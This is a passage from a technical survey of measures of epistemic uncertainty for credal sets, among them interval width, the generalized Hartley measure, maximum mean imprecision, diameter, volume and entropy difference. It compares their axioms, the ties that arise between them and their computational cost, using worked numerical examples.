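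Even without the equal-importance axiom, the fair coin could not score more than 1/2. It scores c/2, and c and c′ must add up to 2. Lowering a while keeping b fixed moves the midpoint down by as much as it increases the half-width, so if c were greater than c′, the total would fall as the interval grew. Monotonicity rules this out, so c is at most 1. Equal importance sets c to 1, which gives the fair coin the highest score that monotonicity allows.

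The gap between the two coins also depends on ruling out random answers. A classifier that picks its answer by tossing a fair coin is wrong with probability 0.5, whatever the true probabilities are. If we allow such answers, the guaranteed error for the untested coin drops from 1 to 0.5, the same as for the fair coin. Upper entropy also gives the two coins the same score.

Combining width with entropy works less well. Adding the width to lower entropy gives 1.27 for [0.1, 0.9] but only 1 for the larger interval [0, 1], and Hüllermeier and colleagues reject the sum because it fails monotonicity. Subtracting the width from upper entropy is meant to give the aleatoric part, but the result can change with more data even when the process generating the data stays the same. For a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, it is 0 before any tosses, rises to 0.64 after nine heads in ten, and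 falls to nearly 0.47 after many more.

### Average interval width

Several measures that agree for two classes no longer agree for three or more. One example is the set of intervals [0.5, 0.7], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3], whose entropy difference is 0.343 bits.

The simplest extension is to average the interval widths. If $\underline{p}_k$ and $\overline{p}_k$ are the lower and upper probabilities of class k, the average interval width is

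$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\overline{p}_k - \underline{p}_k\right).$$

All three intervals in the example have a width of 0.2, so the average is 0.2 as well.

The average interval width depends on the number of classes, including those that every ensemble member rules out. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one certain of the first class and the other certain of the second. If there are only two classes, the average width is 1. Adding 98 classes that both members rule out reduces it to 0.02, although the members disagree just as much. This does not affect how inputs are ranked for a single classifier, but it makes a threshold chosen for ten classes useless for a hundred.

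### The generalized Hartley measure

The Hartley measure, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, applies when some classes are open and the rest are ruled out. A credal set usually leaves different groups of classes open to different degrees. The generalized Hartley measure therefore gives each group a weight and averages the logarithms:

$$GH(Q) = \sum_{A} m(A) \log_2 |A|,$$

where |A| is the number of classes in group A. The weights m(A), known as Möbius weights, come from the lower probabilities. The weight of a group is its lower probability minus the weights of all smaller groups inside it, so it is the part of the lower probability that the smaller groups do not account for.

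For probability intervals, Wang and colleagues give a formula for the lower probability of any group. It is the larger of two numbers, the sum of the lower bounds inside the group and one minus the sum of the upper bounds outside it. For the first two classes in the example, these are 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the lower probability is 0.7. The full calculation is:

| Group | Lower probability | Möbius weight | Logarithm | Contribution in bits |
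|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second class | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third class | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| First and third | 0.7 | 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second and third | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0 | 1.585 | 0 |

The generalized Hartley measure is 0.3 × log₂ 2 = 0.3 bits, because 0.7 of the probability is fixed on single classes and the remaining 0.3 is open between two classes. If that 0.3 were open among all three classes, the measure would be 0.3 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.48 bits. When there are only two classes and one has the probability interval [a, b], a is fixed on that class, 1 − b is fixed on the other, and b − a is open between them, so the measure equals the interval width.

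This interpretation requires nonnegative weights, but some weights can be negative. If each of four classes has the interval [0.1, 0.3], every group of three classes gets a weight of −0.2. The formula still gives 0.33 bits, but a negative share of probability has no obvious meaning. Lower probabilities whose weights are never negative are called belief functions, and the generalized Hartley measure has its best mathematical properties on them.

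### Maximum mean imprecision

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) proposes a measure called maximum mean imprecision. Suppose a function assigns a payoff to each class. The upper and lower probabilities give a high and a low estimate of the average payoff, respectively. Maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between these two estimates over a chosen family of functions.

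In the total variation form, each function pays 1 if a particular event occurs and 0 otherwise. The measure then reduces to the largest gap between upper and lower probability:

$$\max_{A} \left(\overline{P}(A) - \underline{P}(A)\right).$$

An event and its complement always have the same gap between upper and lower probability, because the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its complement. With three classes, every event is a single class, the complement of a single class, or trivial, so the measure equals the width of the widest single-class interval, which is 0.2 in the example.

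With four or more classes, the gap for an event can be wider than any single class's interval. Suppose one member predicts (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). Each class's interval is 0.3 wide, but the probability of "first or second class" ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so maximum mean imprecision is 0.6. If the first two classes are kinds of cat and the other two are kinds of dog, this gap reflects the members' disagreement about whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

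Chau and colleagues also calculate maximum mean imprecision for a standard model in robust statistics, which mixes a known distribution with an arbitrary unknown one. The measure equals ε, the unknown distribution's share of the mixture, so a share of 5 percent gives a value of 0.05.

### The total variation diameter

In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García and colleagues start from distances between distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which equals half the sum of their differences over all classes:

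$$d(p, q) = \max_{A} |p(A) - q(A)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k} |p_k - q_k|.$$

The proposed measure of epistemic uncertainty is half the diameter of the credal set, which is the largest distance between any two of its distributions. In the example, the corners (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) are ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2 apart. No two distributions in the set are farther apart, so the diameter is 0.2 and the measure is 0.1.

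The diameter of a credal set always equals its maximum mean imprecision in the total variation form. Two distributions in the set cannot differ on an event by more than the gap between the event's upper and lower probabilities. For the event with the largest gap, one distribution attains the upper probability and another attains the lower, so the distance between them is at least that gap. Half the diameter therefore ranks credal sets in the same order as maximum mean imprecision, with values half as large.

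The factor of one half ensures that epistemic uncertainty never exceeds total uncertainty. To define total uncertainty, González-García and colleagues find, for each class, the largest distance from any distribution in the set to complete certainty about that class, then take the smallest of these values. By the triangle inequality, two distributions in the set can be no further apart than the sum of their distances to certainty about the class that gives this smallest value. The diameter of the set is therefore at most twice the total uncertainty.

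Under total variation, total uncertainty is one minus the highest lower probability of any class, which again is the lowest error probability that a fixed answer can guarantee. With two classes, it is min(1 − a, b), which again equals the lowest aleatoric value plus the epistemic part, here the full diameter b − a. This sum doesn't carry over to more classes. For the box built from the three weather forecasts in the first section, the lowest aleatoric value is 0.3 and the diameter is 0.6, which add up to 0.9, while total uncertainty is only 0.8.

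The diameter depends only on the two most distant distributions, so one bad ensemble member can determine it. Suppose nine members predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for one input and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for another, and a faulty tenth member always predicts the third class with certainty. The diameter is 0.95 for the first input and 0.7 for the second, so the input on which the nine sound members are more confident gets the higher score. González-García and colleagues found the same pattern when they added such a member to ensembles that classify images of clothing and house numbers. Almost every input had a diameter close to 1, and the few inputs with lower scores were those where the sound members gave some probability to the class the faulty member predicted. They attribute the problem to the credal set, but acknowledge that their measures may be more sensitive to it than other measures are.

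Distances other than total variation suit some tasks better. If the classes are stages of a disease, a disagreement between stages 1 and 2 matters less than one between stages 1 and 4. Total variation treats the two disagreements alike, but the Wasserstein distance treats the second as larger because it takes into account how far probability has to move.

### The largest gap or the number of alternatives

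Maximum mean imprecision reaches its highest value whenever the credal set contains two distributions that give positive probability to no class in common. With three classes, a credal set that excludes the third but allows any probabilities for the first two has a maximum mean imprecision of 1, the same as a set that allows any probabilities for all three. The other measures do distinguish these two sets: the generalized Hartley measure is 1 bit for the first and 1.585 bits for the second, and the average width is 0.67 and 1.

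Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, derive a formula that connects the two approaches for credal sets from conformal prediction. This method compares each possible label of a new input with labelled calibration examples and gives it a p-value, which is low if the label would make the input look unusual. Chau and colleagues set the highest p-value to 1 and use the largest p-value in a group of classes as the group's upper probability. If α₂ is the second-largest p-value, α₃ the third-largest and so on, the measures become

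$$\text{maximum mean imprecision} = \alpha_2, \qquad GH = \sum_{j=2}^{K} \alpha_j \log_2 \frac{j}{j-1}.$$

With p-values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, maximum mean imprecision is 0.4 and the generalized Hartley measure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.585 = 0.46 bits. If the third p-value rises to 0.4, maximum mean imprecision stays at 0.4, but the Hartley measure rises to 0.63 bits. Both belong to a family of measures that differ only in how much weight they give lower-ranked classes. The family ranges from a measure that counts every competitor to the top class equally to maximum mean imprecision, which counts only the strongest competitor. The Hartley measure lies between these and gives each further competitor less weight.

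The better measure depends on the decision. A doctor choosing between two treatments may care only about the strongest rival to the leading diagnosis, while a laboratory planning tests may need to know how many diagnoses are still possible. However, Chau and colleagues interpret their conformal scores as total uncertainty, because p-values also reflect randomness in the labels.

### Why volume fails

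Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?*, show that the volume of a credal set works as a measure of epistemic uncertainty for two classes, where it is the length of the probability interval, but works poorly for more than two.

With three classes, volume means area in the triangle of distributions. Suppose one member predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and another predicts (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). They disagree sharply, and the diameter of the set is 0.85. But the convex hull of two points is a line segment with zero area, the same area as a single precise prediction.

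The problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. The distributions over K classes form a shape with K − 1 dimensions, while the hull of M members' predictions has at most M − 1. With ten networks and a hundred classes, the hull therefore always has zero volume. A box credal set can have positive volume, but its volume is also zero if all the members assign the same probability to even one class.

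Sale and colleagues consider two repairs. The first measures each set in its own dimension, using length for a segment and area for a triangle. A triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.2 then has a size of 0.05, while its base alone has a size of 0.5, so part of the set measures larger than the whole. This repair also violates continuity, because the triangle's area shrinks towards zero as it gets flatter, but the segment that remains in the limit has a size of 0.5. The second replaces a segment with a triangle whose area equals the segment's length, but it violates continuity too.

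Volume is also a problematic measure for sets with positive volume when there are many classes. Sale and colleagues prove that most of the volume then lies close to the boundary. If a set shrinks by 1 percent in every direction, its diameter also shrinks by 1 percent. Its volume falls by 1 percent with two classes but by 63 percent with a hundred, because it is multiplied by 0.99 for each of the 99 dimensions. The exact boundary of a credal set is usually somewhat arbitrary, so a measure should not depend on it so heavily.

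### What upper and lower probabilities leave out

Average width, the generalized Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision use only the upper and lower probabilities of classes or events. Two different credal sets that share all these bounds therefore get the same scores.

Halpern's two bags of marbles, from the first section, have identical probability bounds. For both bags, the average width is 0.67, the generalized Hartley measure is 1 bit and the maximum mean imprecision is 1. Blue and yellow always have equal probabilities in one bag but not in the other. The measures do not reflect this difference because the bounds do not show how the probabilities of blue and yellow depend on each other.

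The same happens with any box and convex hull built from one ensemble with three classes. Each event is then a class or the complement of one, so the two sets have the same bounds for every event. For the three weather forecasts, the box is larger than the hull, but these measures give both the same value.

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* raises this objection to maximum mean imprecision and presents the diameter as a measure computed from the credal set itself. Under total variation, the two quantities are equal, so the objection also applies to the diameter. With other distances, the diameter can be smaller than the corresponding maximum mean imprecision, so it can reflect information that the bounds don't contain.

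Entropy measures can sometimes detect such differences. For two members that predict (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the entropy difference is 0.72 bits for the hull and 0.80 bits for the box. The box has the larger difference because it contains a more even distribution than any mixture of the members. The diameter is 0.6 for both.

The missing information can also make the generalized Hartley measure too large. Bronevich and Rozenberg construct a credal set over 100 classes for which the measure is 5.91 bits, while upper entropy, which is meant to measure total uncertainty, is 5.67 bits. Subtracting the Hartley measure from upper entropy would give a negative aleatoric uncertainty. A larger credal set has the same lower probabilities as the one in their example, so the Hartley measure gives both sets the larger set's value.

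### Which axioms the measures satisfy

All four size measures are bounded and continuous, never fall when the set grows, and are zero only for a single distribution. They differ on axioms about combined outcomes. A few examples with coins illustrate this, with the entropy difference for comparison:

| Measure | One untested coin | Two untested coins | Two fair coins with an unknown link | The same pair, recording only whether they match |
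|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average interval width | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Generalized Hartley measure | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the diameter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second column of values shows whether each measure is additive. The Hartley measure and the entropy difference double when we add a second untested coin. The other measures have a fixed maximum, so they cannot double.

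The linked coins also show that the size measures are not subadditive on general credal sets, because each coin alone scores zero on every one of these measures but the pair scores more. Chau and colleagues, in their paper on maximum mean imprecision, state that the generalized Hartley measure satisfies all six standard axioms, which is true for belief functions but not for this pair. Their theorem that maximum mean imprecision is subadditive assumes that the lower probabilities are 2-monotone and that each payoff is the sum of one payoff per coin, which rules out a bet on whether the coins match. They also list the entropy difference as failing monotonicity, but it satisfies that axiom, as the previous section explained.

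The last column concerns a further property, that merging outcomes should not increase uncertainty. Recording only whether the coins match discards detail, yet average width rises from 0.5 to 1 and the Hartley measure from 0.83 to 1. The entropy difference can rise too. Bronevich and Rozenberg give an example with three classes, where the third has a probability of exactly 0.5 and the first two share the rest in unknown proportions. Merging the second and third classes raises the entropy difference from 0.5 bits to 1 bit. Maximum mean imprecision never rises when outcomes are merged, because every event that remains was already an event before the merger. This is useful when someone later groups a classifier's many narrow classes into broader ones.

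No measure of imprecision can satisfy all these requirements, as Bronevich and Rozenberg prove with the linked coins. A subadditive measure must give the pair a score of zero. But whether the coins match is completely unknown, so that question must score more than zero. Merging outcomes would then increase the measured uncertainty, which another requirement forbids. Bronevich and Rozenberg consider subadditivity less important than that requirement. This seems reasonable for classification, where a model usually predicts one label at a time and broader categories are common.

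### How the cost grows

Average width takes the least computation of these measures. It requires the minimum and maximum probability for each class, so the computation grows with M × K for M members and K classes.

The generalized Hartley measure takes by far the most computation. A direct calculation goes through every group of classes and every smaller group inside it. Each class can be in both groups, only in the larger one or in neither, so K classes give 3^K combinations, which is 59,049 for ten classes and about 3.5 billion for twenty. With a hundred classes, there are about 10³⁰ groups even before counting the smaller groups inside them. Wang and colleagues cite the amount of computation as an obstacle to using the measure in practice.

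Maximum mean imprecision can be computed for the convex hull of an ensemble without going through all 2^K events in its definition, because it equals the hull's diameter. The two most distant distributions in the hull are always members of the ensemble, so it is enough to compare the members in pairs. For M members and K classes, the work grows with M² × K. Ten members and a hundred classes require 45 comparisons of a hundred numbers each.

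The shortcut doesn't work for box credal sets, which can have far more corners than the ensemble has members. For these, Chau and colleagues give an upper limit on maximum mean imprecision, equal to one minus the sum of the classes' lower probabilities. Computing it takes only K steps. They derive the limit by replacing the credal set with a larger one that keeps these lower probabilities and drops all other constraints. The limit is exact for two classes, but in the three-class example it is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, while the exact value is 0.2.

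The limit can be much too high. For four classes, each with the interval [0.1, 0.3], it is 0.6, while the exact value is 0.2. The sum of the upper probabilities minus one is a second limit, which takes the same amount of computation and is 0.2 here. Neither limit can fall below the exact value, so it is safe to take the smaller one.

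## When do credal sets of different sizes get the same entropy value?

Two credal sets have the same entropy difference whenever the gap between highest and lowest entropy is the same in both, and this can happen with sets of very different sizes. Five intervals for the probability of one class in a two-class problem are enough to demonstrate it:

| Interval | Upper entropy | Lower entropy | Entropy difference | Width |
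|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.2] | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 0.2 |
| [0.4, 0.6] | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.2 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| [0, 0.5] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The intervals [0.5, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.6] match on all three entropy values, although the second is twice as wide. The same is true of [0, 0.5] and [0, 1]. The intervals [0, 0.2] and [0.4, 0.6] are equally wide, but the entropy difference is 25 times as large for [0, 0.2].

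### Sets that contain the uniform distribution

Upper entropy is 1 bit in four of the five rows because those intervals contain 0.5. With K classes, every set that contains the uniform distribution has an upper entropy of log₂ K, and adding more distributions cannot raise it.

With two classes, upper entropy is 1 bit for every credal set whose distributions disagree about which class is more likely, so [0.49, 0.51] and [0.01, 0.99] get the same value. With more classes, exact ties at the maximum, log₂ K, are less common because a box credal set contains the uniform distribution only if the interval of every class includes 1/K. With ten classes, each class must therefore get a probability of at least 0.1 from some ensemble member. An ensemble whose members give probability only to "cat" and "dog" does not meet this condition, but its credal set can still tie with others at a lower value. Every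 such set that includes an even split between cat and dog has an upper entropy of 1 bit, regardless of its size.

Total entropy has a similar limitation because it depends only on the average prediction. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) describes two ensembles of five fine-tuned versions of a language model. In the first, each version prefers a different answer, and in the second, all five give the same hedged answer. Both ensembles can have the same average prediction. Suppose there are five possible answers and each version in the first ensemble gives 0.8 to its preferred answer and 0.05 to each of the others. The average is 0.2 for every answer, so total entropy is 2.32 bits, the same as if all five versions had given 0.2 to every answer. The probability interval for each answer is [0.05, 0.8] in the first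 ensemble and the single point 0.2 in the second. Mutual information does distinguish the two ensembles, since it is 1.2 bits for the first and 0 for the second.

### Sets that also contain a certain outcome

Lower entropy is zero only if the set contains a distribution that is certain of one class. The entropy difference therefore reaches its maximum, log₂ K, exactly when the set contains both the uniform distribution and a certain outcome. Nothing else in the set matters. Wang and colleagues point this out for three classes, where any credal set that includes the centre of the triangle and one corner gets the same value regardless of its shape. Three such sets have these values:

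| Credal set | Share of the triangle | Entropy difference | Average width | Generalized Hartley measure | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line from the centre to one corner | 0 | 1.585 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Triangle with the centre and two corners as its corners | 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.78 | 1.20 | 1 |
| All distributions | 1 | 1.585 | 1 | 1.585 | 1 |

Someone whose credal set is the line knows that the first class is at least as likely as either of the others, and that the other two are equally likely. Someone whose set contains all distributions knows nothing about the class probabilities, but the entropy difference is the same for both sets.

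The smallest set with the maximum entropy difference is always a line from the uniform distribution to a corner of the simplex. Its diameter is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.99 with a hundred, so any set with the same entropy difference as the set of all distributions has at least half the maximum diameter. Average width varies much more. The line's average width is 2(K − 1)/K², which is 0.5 with two classes, 0.18 with ten and 0.02 with a hundred, while the set of all distributions always has an average width of 1.

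### The effect of location

Equally wide intervals get different entropy differences because the slope of the entropy curve varies. The slope at probability p is log₂((1 − p)/p), so for a narrow interval that does not contain 0.5, the difference is roughly the width multiplied by the size of the slope, which is 1.2 at a probability of 0.3, 3.2 at 0.1 and 6.6 at 0.01. The slope is zero at 0.5, and for a narrow interval centred there, the difference is about 0.72 times the square of the width.

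An interval's location can therefore matter more than its width. The interval [0, 0.003] has an entropy difference of 0.029 bits, the same as [0.4, 0.6], which is 67 times as wide. A narrower interval can also have a larger entropy difference than a wider one. The difference is 0.141 bits for [0, 0.02] but only 0.119 bits for [0.3, 0.7], which is 20 times as wide.

The supplement by Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrates the effect with coin tossing. They apply the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 to three coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and plot each measure against the number of tosses. The width of the interval falls at the same rate for all three coins. The entropy difference also falls as tosses accumulate, but it is highest for the coin with the strongest bias and lowest for the fair one. Averaging over all possible sequences of tosses gives these values:

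| Probability of heads | Width after 10 tosses | Entropy difference after 10 tosses | Width after 100 tosses | Entropy difference after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.111 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.197 | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.443 | 0.02 | 0.061 |

After ten tosses, the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has four times the entropy difference of the fair coin. It takes about 50 tosses to reach the fair coin's ten-toss value. Both values approach zero with more data, but the ratio between them grows to about 14 after a hundred tosses.

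### Why many sets share one value

All these ties occur because the entropy difference depends only on the range of entropies in the set, and different distributions can have the same entropy. With two classes, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 give the same entropy because entropy is symmetric about 0.5. An interval that extends to both sides of 0.5 therefore covers some entropies twice, but the repeats don't widen the range. For example, every interval from a to 0.6 with a between 0.4 and 0.5 has the same entropy range, from 0.971 bits to 1 bit.

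With two classes, if two intervals have the same upper entropy and the same lower entropy, one is at most twice as wide as the other. If the upper entropy is below 1 bit, the interval lies entirely on one side of 0.5, and the two entropies determine both of its ends, up to reflection about 0.5. If the upper entropy is 1 bit, the lower entropy determines the end farther from 0.5, and the other end can lie anywhere from 0.5 to the same distance on the other side. Larger discrepancies, such as the factor of 67 above, require intervals whose entropy ranges have the same length but different positions. Reporting upper and lower entropy separately, and not only their difference, would remove these larger discrepancies.

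With three classes, even the full range of entropy values reflects a credal set's size less well. Points with the same entropy form closed curves around the centre of the triangle, and a long credal set that roughly follows one of these curves hardly varies in entropy. On the line from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), entropy is 1.295 bits at both ends and only 1.369 bits at the midpoint. A line from the same starting point straight towards the centre covers almost the same range if it ends at (0.566, 0.304, 0.130). The entropy difference is 0.074 bits on both lines, but their diameters are 0.3 and 0.034.

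### What happens when a set grows

The entropy difference satisfies monotonicity, so it never falls when a credal set grows, but it can stay the same, as it does when [0, 0.5] grows to [0, 1]. With two classes, the width of the interval rises with every enlargement. With three or more, the measures based on upper and lower probabilities also sometimes stay the same when the set grows, as they do when the convex hull of the three weather forecasts is enlarged to the larger box.

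Chau and colleagues, in their paper on maximum mean imprecision, list the entropy difference as violating monotonicity. The disagreement comes from the wording of the axiom. Hüllermeier and colleagues require a larger value only when one credal set contains the other. Chau and colleagues compare lower probabilities instead. If one prediction gives every event a lower probability no higher than another prediction does, it must have at least as much epistemic uncertainty. A set that contains another always meets this condition, but a set can also meet it without containing the other. Here are two ensembles of two members each:

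| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
| Lower probabilities of the three classes | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Lower probabilities of "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Entropy difference of the convex hull | 0.218 | 0.275 |

Ensemble A has the lower or equal value for every event but the smaller entropy difference, so it violates the axiom as Chau and colleagues word it. The two hulls are separate lines, so neither contains the other. If we enlarge each hull to include every distribution that respects its lower probabilities, the set for A contains the set for B, and A's entropy difference rises to 0.286 bits while B's stays at 0.275. The violation can therefore occur only when a credal set leaves out distributions that its bounds allow, as the hull of an ensemble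 often does. It cannot occur with two classes or with box credal sets.

### Why a value of zero requires convexity

The entropy difference is zero for a single distribution, and it cannot be zero for a larger credal set. A tie between the two would be more serious than any of the ties above, because the measure would then miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. If a credal set contains two different distributions p and q, it also contains their midpoint, because the set is convex. Entropy is strictly concave, so the midpoint has a higher entropy than the average of the entropies of p and q, and the highest and lowest entropies in the set must differ.

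One can also say by how much. The entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of p and q is the mutual information of a two-member ensemble, which is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this divergence cannot be small if the total variation distance is large. Applied to the two most distant distributions in the set, it gives

$$\overline{H}(Q) - \underline{H}(Q) \;\ge\; \frac{D^2}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72\, D^2,$$

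where D is the diameter. This holds for any number of classes. For [0.4, 0.6] the bound is 0.0289 bits and the actual difference is 0.0290, so this interval is almost as wide as a set with its entropy difference can be. A small entropy difference therefore guarantees a fairly small diameter. A large one does not guarantee a large diameter to the same extent, as the 0.141 bits of [0, 0.02] illustrate.

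None of this holds for sets that are not convex. For example, if a set contains only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, both have an entropy of 0.722 bits, so the difference between the highest and lowest entropy is zero, although the two predictions favour opposite classes. The convex set [0.2, 0.8] also contains 0.5, which raises the difference to 0.278 bits. Similarly, a program that computes the difference from only the members of an ensemble, without searching for their most uncertain mixture, can wrongly return zero when the members contradict each other.

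Distance-based measures don't need this precaution. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* lists it as a desirable property that a measure can be calculated from the corners of the set alone. The diameter and lower entropy have this property, but upper entropy doesn't, because the most uncertain distribution usually lies between the corners.

### Mutual information depends on the weights

Mutual information applies to second-order distributions, so it can also produce ties that come from the weights. Some examples for the probability of one class:

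| Second-order distribution | Range of probabilities | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.279 |
| Half on 0.2, half on 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.278 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| One tenth on 0, one tenth on 1, the rest on 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |

All four have an average of 0.5, so total entropy is always 1 bit and only the average entropy of the individual distributions varies. That average is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bits, for the even spread and 0.722 bits for the pair 0.2 and 0.8. Moving the pair to 0.1997 and 0.8003 makes the two averages equal, although the even spread covers a range of 1 and the pair a range of only 0.6. The other rows have the same range as the even spread but very different mutual information. Moving more weight to 0.5 can bring mutual information arbitrarily close to zero without narrowing the range.

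Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy difference of the ensemble's convex hull. The average prediction lies in the hull, so its entropy is at most the upper entropy, and the average entropy of the ensemble members is at least the lower entropy. Mutual information equals the entropy difference for the pairs 0.2 and 0.8, and 0 and 1. For the even spread, the entropy difference is 1 bit and mutual information is about a quarter of a bit.

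If the predictions lie close together, mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{V}{2 \ln 2 \; \bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where V is the variance of the predicted probabilities and p̄ is their average. It therefore measures spread by variance and not by range, and the denominator makes it depend on location as well. An ensemble that predicts 0 and 0.2 has a mutual information of 0.108 bits, and one that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 has 0.029 bits. This is a ratio of less than 4, where the entropy difference gave 25.

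Wimmer and colleagues examined such behaviour systematically. They list six properties that measures for second-order distributions should have. The right-hand column gives the outcome for the entropy-based measures:

| Property | Outcome |
|---|---|
| No measure is negative | Holds |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all weight is on one distribution | Holds |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for an even spread over all distributions | Holds for total entropy, fails for mutual information |
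| Spreading the weight out around an unchanged average raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Total entropy stays the same, mutual information rises |
| Moving the average closer to the uniform distribution, with the same shape, raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Holds for total entropy with two classes, can fail for conditional entropy |
| Moving the weights without changing their shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | Fails for mutual information |

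For the last property, Wimmer and colleagues compare the uniform distributions over [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85]. They report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second value should be 0.043, so the property fails only slightly in their example. The uniform distribution over [0, 0.4] shows the failure more clearly, with mutual information of 0.068 bits.

The table's result for the fourth property contradicts Wimmer and colleagues, who state that mutual information violates it. Mutual information is total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. Spreading the weight around an unchanged average doesn't change total entropy. It does lower the average entropy, because entropy is concave and each distribution is replaced with several others that average to it, so mutual information must rise. Their example goes from equal weights on 0.45 and 0.95 to an even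 spread from 0 to 1. This moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so the property does not apply, and mutual information still rises, from 0.242 to 0.279 bits.

Conditional entropy can violate the fifth property. Suppose the probability 0.3 has weight 0.7 and the probability 0.9 has weight 0.3. Moving both probabilities up by 0.02 raises their average from 0.48 to exactly 0.5, but conditional entropy drops from 0.758 to 0.754 bits, because the point near certainty loses more entropy than the other point gains.

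### The argument for credal width in random-set networks

Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues make a related argument for measuring width. In *Random-Set Neural Networks* (2023), they train image classifiers that can assign probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. The probability assigned to a group, which they call its mass, is the Möbius weight from the generalized Hartley measure. It does not specify how the probability is divided within the group. Such a prediction is mathematically equivalent to a credal set.

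To pick a class, they divide the mass of each group equally among its members. This gives a single distribution, the pignistic probability, which is also the centre of mass of the credal set. They measure uncertainty by the Shannon entropy of the pignistic probability and by what they call credal set width, the width of the probability interval of the most likely class. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) likewise uses pignistic entropy for the prediction's overall uncertainty and the size of the credal set for its epistemic part.

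Credal sets of different sizes get the same pignistic entropy when their pignistic probabilities are the same. Suppose a network with ten classes puts all its mass on the group of all ten, which allows any distribution over the classes. Another network puts a mass of 0.1 on each single class, which allows only the uniform distribution. Both give every class a pignistic probability of 0.1, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, but the credal width is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example for a medical question with four answers. The mass is 0.1 on answer B, 0.1 on answer C and 0.8 on "B or C". The interval for C is [0.1, 0.9], with a width of 0.8, and the pignistic probability is 0.5 for each of the two answers. A model that put 0.5 on B alone and 0.5 on C alone would have the same pignistic entropy, 1 bit, but a width of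 zero.

Manchingal and colleagues also found empirical support when they plotted both measures against the network's confidence, meaning the pignistic probability of its chosen class. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from two datasets the network had not been trained on. Entropy was strongly correlated with confidence in all three, but they saw no clear correlation between width and confidence. Width therefore seems to add information that the confidence score does not contain.

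However, the width and the confidence are not fully independent. Dividing a group's mass equally gives at least half of it to classes other than the chosen one, so the width can be at most twice the probability that the prediction assigns to the other classes. For example, a confidence of 0.95 limits the width to 0.1. The width can take any value only when the confidence is 0.5 or lower, and in that range it can be used to distinguish a network that lacks evidence from one that has learned that the outcome is random.

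This objection applies to the entropy of a single averaged prediction but not to the entropy difference. The entropy difference is 3.32 and 0 bits for the two ten-class networks, and 0.53 and 0 bits for the two medical models, so it distinguishes the two models in each pair, as width does.

Width also has weaknesses in these networks. The raw outputs do not always form valid probabilities, and Achara and colleagues show that correcting them can change an answer's width for unrelated reasons. If the raw values are 0.6 for "B or C" and 0.6 for A, dividing each by their sum gives C a width of 0.5. Raising only A's value to 0.9 reduces C's width to 0.4.

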